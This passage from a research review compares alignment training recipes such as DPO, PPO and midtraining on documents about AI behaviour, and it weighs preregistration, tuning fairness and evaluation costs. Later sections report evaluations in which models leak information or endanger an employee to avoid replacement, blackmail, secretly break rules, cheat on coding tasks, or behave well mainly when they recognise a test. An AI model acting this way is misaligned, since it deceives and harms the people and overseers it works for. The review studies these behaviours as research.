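| Several seeds with uncertainty | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Six of nine recipes | Yes |
| Deviations reported | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

The two criteria that most of the studies meet are among the easiest, since starting from one checkpoint takes no extra work and scoring it takes one more evaluation. Dated plans, reported deviations, equal tuning and an untouched test are rare. The sample isn't random, so these counts can't show how common each practice is in the field. The 2024 studies are here because they directly compare two widely used methods, and two of the 2026 studies because they report unusual checks, such as equivalence tests or a frozen plan, so a random sample might well meet fewer of the criteria.

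### The starting checkpoint

Xu and colleagues ran part of their study on SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers labelled for helpfulness and safety. They trained Llama 2 7B with both methods from two checkpoints, one after SFT on general instructions and one after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers. They also tried removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe. The table gives the percentage of answers that the dataset's evaluation models rated as safe.

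| Starting checkpoint and training pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| General SFT, all pairs | 55.4 | 99.5 |
| Further SFT on safe answers, all pairs | 71.8 | 99.6 |
| Both-unsafe pairs removed | 80.8 | 92.6 |
| Both-safe pairs removed as well | 95.8 | 94.9 |

In the last two rows, DPO started from the safer checkpoint. PPO apparently started from the general one, since the baseline for its filtering experiments has the same scores as the run in the first row.

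The study's main results compare DPO's 95.8 per cent from the last row with PPO's 99.5 from the first, so the two runs differ in starting checkpoint and data as well as in method. Using the last row makes DPO look better on safety but worse on helpfulness. Before the second filter, DPO's helpfulness score was 2.46, above the 1.69 given for PPO in the main results. The second filter cut it to −2.86, the figure in the main results.

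The matched runs in the first two rows still clearly favour PPO on both helpfulness and safety. With both filters, however, DPO was safer and more helpful, at −2.86 against −8.04, because PPO's model often refused to answer. So the abstract's claim that PPO can surpass other methods "in all cases" is too strong.

Xu and colleagues also explain why DPO might depend so much on its starting checkpoint. DPO's objective compares only the two answers in each pair. Suppose a model can give three answers. The reference copy gives the first two equally often and never gives the third, and the training data consist of one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. The loss is then log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the trained model's probabilities of giving the first and second answers. This is lowest whenever b is zero, so a model that gives the first answer 10 per cent of the time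 and the third 90 per cent of the time has the same loss as one that always gives the first.

PPO avoids this outcome because it penalises departures from the reference copy on answers the model itself generates. Further SFT on SafeRLHF's answers brings the starting checkpoint closer to the training pairs, which may be why it raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points and barely changed PPO's.

A shared starting checkpoint also helps researchers choose questions. Gupta and Gupta asked the starting model each question without a passage and kept the 1,089 it answered correctly. They gave every trained model those same questions, so forgetting facts couldn't make a recipe's test easier. Their main score still leaves out answers that match neither the passage nor the memorised fact, so its denominator can change. When they altered the models' internal activity in later experiments, this kind of problem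 changed one estimated effect by a factor of four, and they switched to a fixed denominator.

### Unequal tuning

PPO's lead over DPO in programming depended on how much work Xu and colleagues put into PPO. Before preference training, their 34B model solved 38.6 per cent of the introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with five attempts per problem. Their first version of PPO lowered this to 18.0. Normalising the training signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference copy of the model raised it to 44.4. An iterative form of DPO, which trains on the model's own newly labelled answers, reached 34.2, which is 16 points above the first version of PPO and 10 below the final one.

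Xu and colleagues gave DPO less attention. They give one learning rate for it, but they tried several batch sizes, reporting the best result, and three values of β on two tasks. On CodeContest, a harder programming test, DPO lowered the model's score from 15.2 per cent to zero, while PPO raised it to 22.4 per cent. They conclude that DPO fails on challenging tasks. Unsuitable settings could also have caused the fall to zero, and trying other learning rates would have been an obvious check.

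Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods in pilot runs. For DPO they tried three learning rates and three values of β. For PPO they tried four strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, along with different batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data. They don't say how many runs each method got. They chose a β of 0.01 for DPO, which is a tenth of Xu and colleagues' default and below all three values that Xu's group searched. PPO's lead was much smaller than in Xu's study, but the models and benchmarks differ too, so tuning may not be the reason.

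Gupta and Gupta let the amount of training vary along with the data and the objective. GRPO ran for 200 steps, SFT made two passes over 1,500 examples, and DPO made three passes over 4,500 pairs. They say their conclusions concern these recipes, which is the right scope for such a design.

Kou and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning none of their recipes. Each recipe used the published DPO settings for OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and combined 120,000 shared preference pairs with 60,000 of its own. Leaving every recipe untuned can still favour one of them, as Li's comparison of eight untuned algorithms showed with SimPO.

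How the researchers built the data mattered more. Kou and colleagues' recipe, calibrated accommodation pairs (CAP), rewards a reply for using about as much dialect as the user does. The rival recipe, "one-sided" pairs, always ranks a dialect reply above a standard one. The researchers measured convergence, which is 0 if the model replies to dialect users just as it replies to Standard English users, and 1 if its replies differ as much as the users' requests do. On dialect features absent from the added pairs, CAP raised convergence by 0.173 over a control recipe, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.043.

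However, the one-sided pairs came from a version of the software that predated a formatting fix. When Kou and colleagues rebuilt them with the newer version, the gain rose to 0.201, slightly more than CAP's. CAP's remaining advantage is that it added almost no dialect features to replies for Standard English users, while the rebuilt one-sided recipe added 0.378 per 100 words.

### Choices that used the test

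Ivison and colleagues used the same 11 benchmarks to choose their training data and to compare the methods. They first trained DPO models on 14 preference datasets. They chose four of the five datasets for the comparison with PPO because those had scored best of their type or second best overall in that first round.

Because DPO had produced those scores, any luck in them favoured DPO. The DPO result for UltraFeedback, the winning dataset, was reused unchanged in the comparison. PPO still beat DPO on all five datasets, so this bias can't explain PPO's lead and may have reduced it.

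Xu and colleagues' study has the opposite risk. They chose PPO's checkpoints on validation data, as they should. But they also report APPS scores to show the benefit of each PPO improvement, and the last of these equals the final test result, so they evidently measured at least the last version on the test set. They don't say whether those scores influenced which improvements they kept, or which data they used to choose DPO's batch size.

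Gupta and Gupta show how much results can depend on whether the training and test data share a source. They trained a model with DPO on pairs from ConFiQA, a dataset of questions with contradictory passages. This raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent on ConFiQA questions. For the same starting model, the share rose only from 55.8 to 64.6 per cent on CounterFact, which was not used in training. CounterFact is the better guide to how well the recipe works on other data, and DPO still had the highest score there.

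Janiak and colleagues tested on several datasets outside the training distribution, but their choice of judge was weaker. Llama 3.1 70B compared each answer with a reference answer. For the two unfamiliar safety datasets, it had also drafted the references, which people then reviewed and corrected. The judge may therefore favour answers that resemble its own, as with HREF in the Tülu 3 study. Janiak and colleagues repeated the grading with two other judges as a check.

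They also compared the judge with human experts on 1,920 answers. Agreement was 98 per cent on safety, 78 on factuality and 63 on conciseness, so PPO's advantage in conciseness is the least certain of the main findings.

### What the error bars cover

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's lead was statistically significant but don't mention repeating runs with different seeds. PPO led by 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 points on the five datasets. A paired t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.04, which agrees with the reported "p < 0.05". Each lead comes from a separate pair of runs, so the test accounts for some of the random variation in training, but not for the choice of benchmark questions, which were the same every time.

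The averages for individual skills are less reliable. PPO led DPO by an average of 2.3 points in safety, but that lead came from a single dataset of chatbot conversations, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by 0.2 points on average.

Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare PPO's and DPO's replies to 100 dialogue prompts. It preferred PPO's reply 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in five. The dialogue result is therefore much weaker than the safety and programming results, although human raters preferred PPO by a slightly larger margin.

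Janiak and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the prompts, which leaves out seed noise.

Gupta and Gupta trained six of their nine recipes with four seeds each. They also tested whether GRPO's effect was small enough to count as equivalent to zero. Two GRPO recipes passed, with average gains of 0.6 and 1.7 points.

Gupta and Gupta took their margin of 4.4 points from the study's own results. It was the gain they had observed from SFT on contradictory passages compared with SFT without them. Based on the published intervals, the first GRPO recipe would have passed with any margin above about 1.0 point, and the second with any margin above about 3.5. If they had chosen a margin of three points in advance, the second result would have been inconclusive. They mainly use the tests to argue that GRPO gained less than SFT did, and the tests do support that claim.

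### One frozen plan and what happened to it

Of the five, only Kou and colleagues report a preregistration. They froze it at 02:51 Hong Kong time on 1 October 2026, about five hours later than planned because of an outage, and released the file, its hash and a log of deviations. They say no output from the main runs existed at that point, and they date the result files behind their table of outcomes to 1 October as well. A large cluster could produce many results in a day, but they name no registry that could confirm the freeze came first, so the record counts as only "partly" public and dated.

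They wrote a separate set of five criteria for CAP before seeing any of its results. They tested it on 300 requests that were not in the pilot, and did not adjust the recipe after the pilot showed that it used too little dialect. CAP met two of the five criteria on OLMo-2-1B.

| What CAP had to do | Result on OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|
| Raise convergence by at least 0.02 over the control | Passed: 0.173 |
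| Match the user's amount of dialect better than one-sided pairs, without adding dialect for Standard English users | Failed |
| Follow changes in the user's amount of dialect more closely than one-sided pairs | Failed |
| Lose no more than two points on IFEval | Passed: interval from −0.7 to +4.9 |
| Use no more dialect than the control when asked for Standard English | Failed: 0.68 more features per 100 words |

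The abstract mentions the gain in convergence and the lack of harm to instruction following, but none of the three failures. The main text reports all three because the criteria were on record. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, CAP raised convergence by 0.017, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.026. That would have looked like a positive result if the first criterion had not set a minimum of 0.02.

The third registered criterion was poorly designed. It required CAP's use of dialect to rise more steeply with the user's than the one-sided recipe's did. For Singlish, the one-sided recipe had a slope of 3.6, so it exaggerated every increase, and even a perfect match, with a slope of 1, would have failed. CAP did follow users poorly, with a slope of 0.19.

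The deviation log affects how much confidence readers can place in the study's other headline finding. Kou and colleagues report that in all ten families of open models they examined, DPO favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. They added the test behind this result after registering their plan. The registered analysis pointed the same way in nine families, but the interval excluded zero in only two. They disclose this in the main text, so readers can treat the finding as a promising exploratory result.

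The log also shows that they added the largest amount of dialect training data, 60,000 pairs, after the original plan. The planned amounts, up to 20,000 pairs, had no detectable effect on convergence for untrained features. With 60,000 pairs, four runs gained between 0.023 and 0.090.

### Looking for a registered comparison

An initial literature search found preregistered evaluations of existing models and preregistered training studies, but no registered comparison of alignment recipes that met all eight criteria. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search was not a systematic review, some registered plans may still be private, and a company could run such a comparison without publishing it.

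The most similar preregistered studies address different questions. Chen, Le and colleagues measured changes in a model's internal activity, and Xu and Chen varied prompts and settings without training any models. Tülu 3 and Anthropic's study of automated researchers have stronger final tests than most of the five comparisons here, but neither reports a registered plan.

Kou and colleagues' study comes closest to meeting every criterion. It lacks only a public registry entry made before the first run and the starting checkpoint's scores on the 300 test requests, reported alongside those of the trained models.

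## What does the design cost?

The two parts missing from Kou and colleagues' study would have cost very little. Tuning every recipe equally and training each one with several seeds costs far more. For R recipes, the total is roughly:

cost = R × T × (t + d) + R × S × (t + f) + (d + f) + Q + H

T is the number of tuning runs per recipe and S the number of final seeds. One training run costs t, scoring a model on the development suite costs d, and scoring it on the sealed test and the capability tests costs f. The standalone term (d + f) is the cost of testing the starting checkpoint. Q is the cost of writing and guarding the sealed test, and H is the cost of the rest of the researchers' time.

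### One hundred runs instead of 23

Comparing four recipes, with 20 tuning runs and five final seeds for each, takes 4 × (20 + 5) = 100 training runs. Researchers who tune only their own recipe and train the other three once each at published settings need 20 + 3 = 23.

The frozen design adds 60 tuning runs for the rivals and 20 final runs but removes the need for the three single runs, a net increase of 77 training runs. The whole increase comes from equal tuning and repeated seeds, which a fair comparison needs even without a registered plan. Registering the plan and sealing the test add no training runs.

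The price of a run varies much more than the number of runs. In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 graphics processor cost $2.74 an hour in transactions, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table uses $3, the rate Li assumed. The two Tülu 3 rows are based on the trial runs in which Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, and on an assumed eight H100s per node, as in their other training.

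| Training run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 100 runs | Price of 23 runs | Price of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on one GPU | 0.5 | 50 | $35 | $150 |
| Li's DPO at 7B | 6 | 600 | $410 | $1,800 |
| Tülu 3's DPO trial | 32 | 3,200 | $2,200 | $9,600 |
| Tülu 3's PPO trial | 448 | 44,800 | $31,000 | $134,000 |

Recipes with several stages cost more. Tülu 3's final 8B model took 192 GPU-hours of SFT, 80 of DPO and 520 of reinforcement learning. A hundred runs of all three stages would cost about $238,000 at 8B and about $2.2 million at 70B. If the recipes differ only in their last stage, the group can avoid most of the repetition by training the earlier stages once and starting every run from that checkpoint.

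Small models make large comparisons affordable. Li's whole study, about 240 runs, took about 235 H100-hours, or $705. The total is approximate because the training items in Li's breakdown add up to 161 hours, not the stated 176. Nine reinforcement learning runs on the smallest model used 54 GPU-hours, while the 100 runs comparing DPO variants used only 30.

### Evaluation and judging

Evaluation took about a quarter of Li's total, or 16 minutes per model. It can take more GPU time than training if the models write long answers. In *Don't Pass@k* (2025), running 20 models 80 times each on 120 competition mathematics problems took 7,445 GPU-hours, at about 15,000 tokens per problem. One pass by one model therefore took 4.7 GPU-hours on average. At that rate, scoring 100 trained models and the starting checkpoint would take about 470 GPU-hours, over nine times as long as training the models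 for half an hour each.

Broad suites take even more compute. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours per open model for HELM, a suite of 42 scenarios that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Even at 540 GPU-hours each, evaluating 101 models would take more computing time than all the PPO training in the table. A group using a suite this large should run it only on the starting checkpoint and the final models.

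Running nine models once on nine benchmarks for agents, which act over many steps, costs about $40,000, and Hugging Face estimates that eight repetitions would raise this to $320,000. Those prices include expensive commercial models, so testing a 7B model on the group's own hardware would probably cost much less.

A model judge costs little when the answers are short. In *VLURes* (2025), a test of models that read images and text, grading 1.28 million answers with Gemini 1.5 Pro cost an estimated $1,191, or less than a tenth of a cent each. The judge's output accounted for only $32 of that, so it can't have been much more than a score for each answer. In the four-recipe example, the 80 tuning runs and the starting checkpoint each answer 200 questions, and 21 models each answer 400 sealed questions, for a total of 24,600 answers. Grading them at the same rate would cost about $23.

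Longer material costs more to judge. The judges in *PlaylistEval* (2026) compared pairs of answers about very long videos, and Gemini 3.1 Pro processed about 107,000 tokens per pair, which cost 13 cents. Its price per token was almost the same as in *VLURes*, so the difference in cost came from length. Cost also depends on the choice of judge. A small Gemma model that the researchers ran themselves graded all 630 pairs for $1.69, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $82.21.

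### Writing and guarding the sealed test

Private questions can cost more than all the computing if experts write them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $566,000 on expert time for GDPval, a test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. That is $429 per task. The estimate assumes five 109-minute reviews per task, paid at the occupation's average wage, and includes nothing for writing the task. The researchers have only low-to-medium confidence in the estimate and think the true cost was probably higher.

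Questions about sycophancy are much simpler. If writing and checking each one takes 15 minutes, 400 questions take 100 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that comes to $15,000, more than 100 DPO runs would cost at Tülu 3's rate. If the group also spends 40 hours on the plan and its scripts, and the colleague spends 20 on secure storage, a rehearsal and the final evaluation, those 60 hours add $9,000. With half-hour training runs, people's time would make up nearly the whole cost of the comparison.

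Language models can write questions for much less. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* reports a cost of under $1,000 for a synthetic set with at least 50 questions for each of 43 occupations, or less than 50 cents per question. The colleague could draft the questions with a different open model, so that they don't share a source with the training data, and then check each one by hand. At five minutes per question, checking would take 33 hours and cost $5,000.

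AI agents could also do some of the tuning. An agent costs about $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' study, so 50 hours of supervising training would cost $200, compared with $7,500 for a researcher who watched throughout. People would still need to check the agent's work.

### Delay, surprises and ageing

A larger comparison takes longer unless the group can rent more hardware. On the nodes in Tülu 3's trials, 100 runs one after another would take 17 days for DPO and 117 for PPO, while 23 runs would take 4 and 27 days. Prices can rise in the meantime. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rental prices had risen 35 per cent since January 2026. The group should therefore set the plan's budgets in GPU-hours and keep some money in reserve, or it may have to drop some of the final seeds.

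The frozen design also makes it harder to follow up a surprise. Suppose the group finds halfway through tuning that two recipes work better combined than alone. It can explore the combination freely, but adding it to the main comparison as a fifth recipe requires an amendment and 25 more runs. If the colleague has already opened the sealed test, the group also needs new questions, which cost another $15,000 if people write them. A group that doesn't yet know which recipes are worth comparing should explore before registering a plan.

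Newer models can make the frozen checkpoint less relevant. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, found in 2026 that the lead on its capabilities index lasted a median of about seven weeks. A comparison that takes 117 days could start from the leading model and finish after two others have overtaken it. This matters less for a group that uses an open 7B model, which was never the most capable available.

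Evaluation suites become outdated as researchers find faults in them. Hugging Face describes one in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the original airline tasks. If the group discovers such a fault before it opens the sealed test, it can amend the plan and score the models again, provided it has kept their weights. At two bytes per weight, 100 copies of a 7B model take up about 1.4 terabytes. Rescoring takes much less compute than retraining, but the new scores may show that the group chose the wrong settings, in which case it has to train the final models again.

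### Cheaper versions

Using smaller models usually saves the most. At Li's rates, 100 DPO runs would cost $1,800 at 7B and $100 at 1.5B. The saving may usually be smaller than this, because Li's 3B runs took just 13 minutes, which suggests that the 7B setup was unusually slow. A group that uses smaller models also gives up direct evidence about the larger model, where a different recipe might win.

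Comparing two recipes instead of four halves the number of training runs but provides no evidence about the recipes left out. The group should therefore keep the strongest established rival, even if another would be easier to run.

Stopping weak tuning runs early saves almost as much. If the group trains all 20 variants of each recipe 30 per cent of the way and finishes only the best five, tuning a recipe takes as much computing as 9.5 full runs. The four-recipe comparison then takes as much as 58 full runs instead of 100, though early stopping may discard settings that start slowly.

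A shorter development suite can also reduce computation. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computation needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, uses 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions to estimate the full score, with an error of about 2 per cent. That error is too large to check a capability floor of two points or to compare variants of one recipe, which may differ by less. The group can use a short suite to discard bad settings, then run the full suite on the best few. The reduction is smaller for agent benchmarks, a factor of two to three and a half, because every task involves a long series of actions.

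Several groups could share a custodian and a sealed test. If four groups split the $15,000 set of questions, each would pay $3,750. They would all have to finish training before the custodian opened the test, so the slowest group would delay the others. The questions might also suit some groups' recipes better than others'. Hugging Face recommends publishing models' individual answers in a common format so that other researchers don't have to repeat the evaluations. Researchers can reuse answers from a public development suite this way if the prompts and settings match, but publishing the answers to a sealed test could reveal its questions.

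A sequential stopping rule lets the group end the final runs early if one recipe is clearly ahead. The plan has to allow for the extra look at the data, because testing at the 5 per cent level halfway through and again at the end raises the chance of a false positive to about 8 per cent. Using a threshold of about 2.9 per cent both times brings it back to 5 per cent, at least with enough runs for the usual normal approximation. The custodian should do the halfway test and tell the group only whether to continue. Stopping early makes the estimate of the lead less precise and probably too high, since a lucky first half makes stopping more likely. Only 20 of the 100 runs are final runs, so stopping halfway saves only about ten.

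### Does cost explain the low uptake?

Cost probably explains why some recipes are tuned less than others. Lambert and colleagues did most of their preference-tuning experiments with DPO because PPO was more expensive. They trained the reward model for their PPO comparison only once, without tuning it, and acknowledge that a larger budget might have improved PPO's results. At their rates, 20 more PPO trials would have cost about $27,000.

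Li's decision not to tune the DPO variants is harder to explain by cost. Li wanted to test the defaults that people use and to avoid a very large number of combinations. But 20 trials for each of the 20 methods at 1.5B would have taken about 220 GPU-hours, including evaluation, or $670. That would have nearly doubled the cost of the study but taken little more than a day on the eight H100s that Li lists.

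The parts of the design that take the least work, a dated plan and a log of deviations, need only a few hours. Yet of the five comparisons examined earlier, only Kou and colleagues' has either. Training the 1,601 recipes in Chen and colleagues' study for half an hour each would take about 800 GPU-hours, as much as 16 comparisons of 100 runs each. A group with that much compute could easily have registered a prediction and a decision rule.

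Incentives may better explain why the plans are missing. Researchers do the extra work but readers get most of the benefit, and a fair test may eliminate the advantage that would have made a paper publishable. Machine learning conferences could follow medical journals and require a dated plan for papers that claim one recipe is better than another. This would not require any additional training runs.

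## Does the better recipe stay better outside the frozen comparison?

Freezing a suite keeps researchers from mistaking the effects of tuning for a real improvement, but the suite can still measure the wrong thing. In the sycophancy comparison, every sealed question has a correct answer that the user disputes. Recipe B could win fairly on those questions and still produce a model that praises every bad business plan, because the suite doesn't test requests that have no single correct answer.

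A recipe that wins the frozen comparison could lose its advantage if people need behaviours or use settings that the suite didn't cover, if the developer trains the model further, or if the model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test. The advantage could also disappear on a larger model, since rankings can change with size. Anthropic's study of automated researchers had no separate final test for its larger models.

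Much of the evidence concerns midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. In alignment midtraining, the model trains on documents about how an AI does or should behave, instead of on example conversations. Researchers hope the documents will improve behaviour in situations that no later training example covers.

### Two models that a chat test can't tell apart

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a task in which a model chooses ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about charter-following dispatchers, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When Baines and colleagues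 replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13 per cent.

In conversation, the two models knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A frozen suite of such questions would probably have shown no clear difference between them, however many seeds the researchers used.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

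Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to find out whether text about AI affects how a model behaves in the role of an AI. Their test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook on AI safety.

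Tice and colleagues then generated millions of documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar scenario and takes one of the two actions. They based these only on the article questions and withheld the textbook questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training (SFT and DPO). The "after" columns use the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the prompts for the earlier models.

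| Documents added | Articles, before | Articles, after | Textbook, before | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 4.3 | 19.9 |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 41.3 |

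The documents about aligned AI helped almost as much on the textbook questions as on the article questions, so the models had not simply memorised answers. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on the same broad subject, so the textbook questions are closer to new items from one benchmark than to a new benchmark. On a personality questionnaire, a more distant test, the documents made little difference to broad traits such as openness. They had more effect on traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that effect.

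### Training after the recipe

Post-training also changed which recipe did better. Before post-training, the model given aligned documents only during midtraining made misaligned choices on 6.0 per cent of the article questions, against 9.2 per cent for the model given them throughout. After post-training, the figures were 20.2 and 12.4 per cent. Anyone who planned to post-train but compared the recipes only beforehand would have chosen the wrong one. However, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their error bars cover differences between prompts, not between training runs.

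The effect of further training depends on what it contains. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment rates hardly changed. When they fine-tuned on harmful advice about a narrow subject, such as medicine, all four of their main models became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents throughout.

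Later training on ordinary instruction data can erase one recipe's lead over another. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on their test when trained on documents and 40 per cent when trained on example conversations. This advantage disappeared after instruction-tuning on 5,000 unrelated samples. The original comparison was also uneven, because the model trained on about 5.1 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of answers in the conversations.

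A pre-registered plan should say where in the training process the comparison ends. If a company always adds a reasoning stage, the group comparing the recipes should run that stage on every finished model, test again, and use the second test to decide the result.

### The same fine-tuning with and without an earlier stage

A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss such a spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tuned them on examples of the intended behaviour. They compared these models with others that received only the fine-tuning.

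In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specs that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to pro-American values. They midtrained one Llama 3.1 8B model on each spec, then fine-tuned both identically on the cheese preferences. The first model then favoured affordable options in new domains such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. These differences held on average over four training seeds, and a test about cheese alone could have missed them.

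In a more realistic test, the model acts as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can leak information or endanger an employee to prevent this. The setting differed from the fine-tuning data, which contained only single-turn conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmful actions, averaged over several such tests. The four-seed results come from two Qwen models.

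| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

The added stage caused only part of the fall from the starting rates. Compared with fine-tuning alone, it lowered the rate by 43 points on the first model and seven on the second. The behaviour tested, self-preservation, was also less new than the setting, because the spec for this experiment gave guidance on it.

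The advantage on Qwen3-32B shrank when Li and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, using one seed. With enough examples, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up, and both versions took almost no harmful actions, so the test was too easy to show which was better. Li and colleagues caution that the benefit might not last through intensive reasoning training.

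The agentic experiment also applied the new stage at a different point in training than intended. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the method normally starts from a pretrained model, but these tests started from instruction-tuned ones.

A team at Google DeepMind tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning improved results on all four out-of-distribution safety tests, and midtraining improved results on most of them. The team had worked on midtraining for many weeks without positive results, and its early midtrained models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also used one of the four tests, an automated audit, to improve the method, so the audit results are development scores.

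### OpenAI's test of the same documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports weaker effects from documents that Tice and colleagues had released. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. Each set of documents contained roughly 340 million tokens.

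All three versions then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three finished models had similar general capabilities.

On the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

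The chat evaluations covered seven subjects, including blackmail, compliance with OpenAI's spec, and deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic. The versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The aligned version did better on blackmail, and the misaligned version did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. On every chat evaluation, both did at least as well as the version trained without documents.

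The agentic evaluations tested whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks. The aligned version did best on two of them and worst on another. The three versions' average scores across all the agentic evaluations did not differ significantly.

OpenAI describes one training run for each of the three versions, so a small gap in either direction could be seed noise. The agentic result therefore doesn't establish that the versions are equivalent.

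### Where the two studies disagree

Tice and colleagues conclude that the benefits of aligned documents persist through post-training, while OpenAI concludes that such documents did not meaningfully improve its model's alignment. Yet on the questions both groups used, they found effects in the same direction. They disagree about the size of the effect after post-training, and OpenAI also tested behaviour that Tice and colleagues did not.

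| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents in midtraining | 500 million tokens, 1% of the mix | 340 million tokens, nothing else in the mix |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, no safety data |
| Evaluation | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests, with reasoning before each answer |

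The difference in models could shrink the gap by itself. OpenAI's three versions all chose the aligned action much more often than the smaller models did, so they had less room to improve. In the smaller models, midtraining on aligned instead of misaligned documents cut the final rate of misaligned choices on the article questions from 46.8 to 20.2 per cent, a gap of 27 points. The same proportional cut from a rate of 5 per cent would leave 2.2 per cent, a difference of less than three points.

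Later training probably matters too. Even in the smaller models, SFT and DPO reduced the gap between the two kinds of midtraining from 61 points to 27 on the article questions and from 56 to 21 on the textbook questions. Reinforcement learning may reduce it further. In Baines and colleagues' trading task, midtraining a Gemma model on the charter gave an advantage of 34 points after SFT but only eight after reinforcement learning. However, when the model reasoned before choosing, reinforcement learning lowered the advantage only slightly. OpenAI's models also reasoned first, so reinforcement learning may not be the main explanation.

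The third possible explanation is the evaluation. The documents describe an AI choosing between actions in scenarios much like those in the questions, whereas an agent working on a coding task has to notice an opportunity to cheat without anyone listing the options. The effect may weaken in models of any size when the evaluation is less like the documents. Tice and colleagues could not check this because their models were not capable enough for agentic tests.

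After post-training, the smaller model that had trained on misaligned documents throughout surprisingly made fewer misaligned choices on the article questions than the model with no added documents (26.8 per cent against 41.0 per cent). OpenAI also found that misaligned documents sometimes improved behaviour. Both groups suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, comparing aligned with misaligned documents can understate the effect of adding documents, and every comparison needs a version without them.

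### What a shared suite would add

Both groups could agree on an evaluation suite before training any more models. It could include the textbook questions, new two-option questions from someone who had written none of the documents, and chat scenarios simple enough for a 6.9B model. A custodian would run the full suite on every model after midtraining and after each later stage, using the same prompts and judge.

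The results would help explain the disagreement. If the aligned documents improved both groups' models on the questions but not on the chat scenarios, the likely explanation would be that the scenarios are too unlike the documents. If they improved the smaller models on both and OpenAI's on neither, the cause would more likely be the model or its later training.

A shared suite alone could not separate those last two causes, because the groups' models would still differ in post-training. To separate them, the groups would need to apply both kinds of post-training to the same midtrained checkpoints. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so another group could apply reinforcement learning to them, but models this small may not learn to reason well enough for a fair test.

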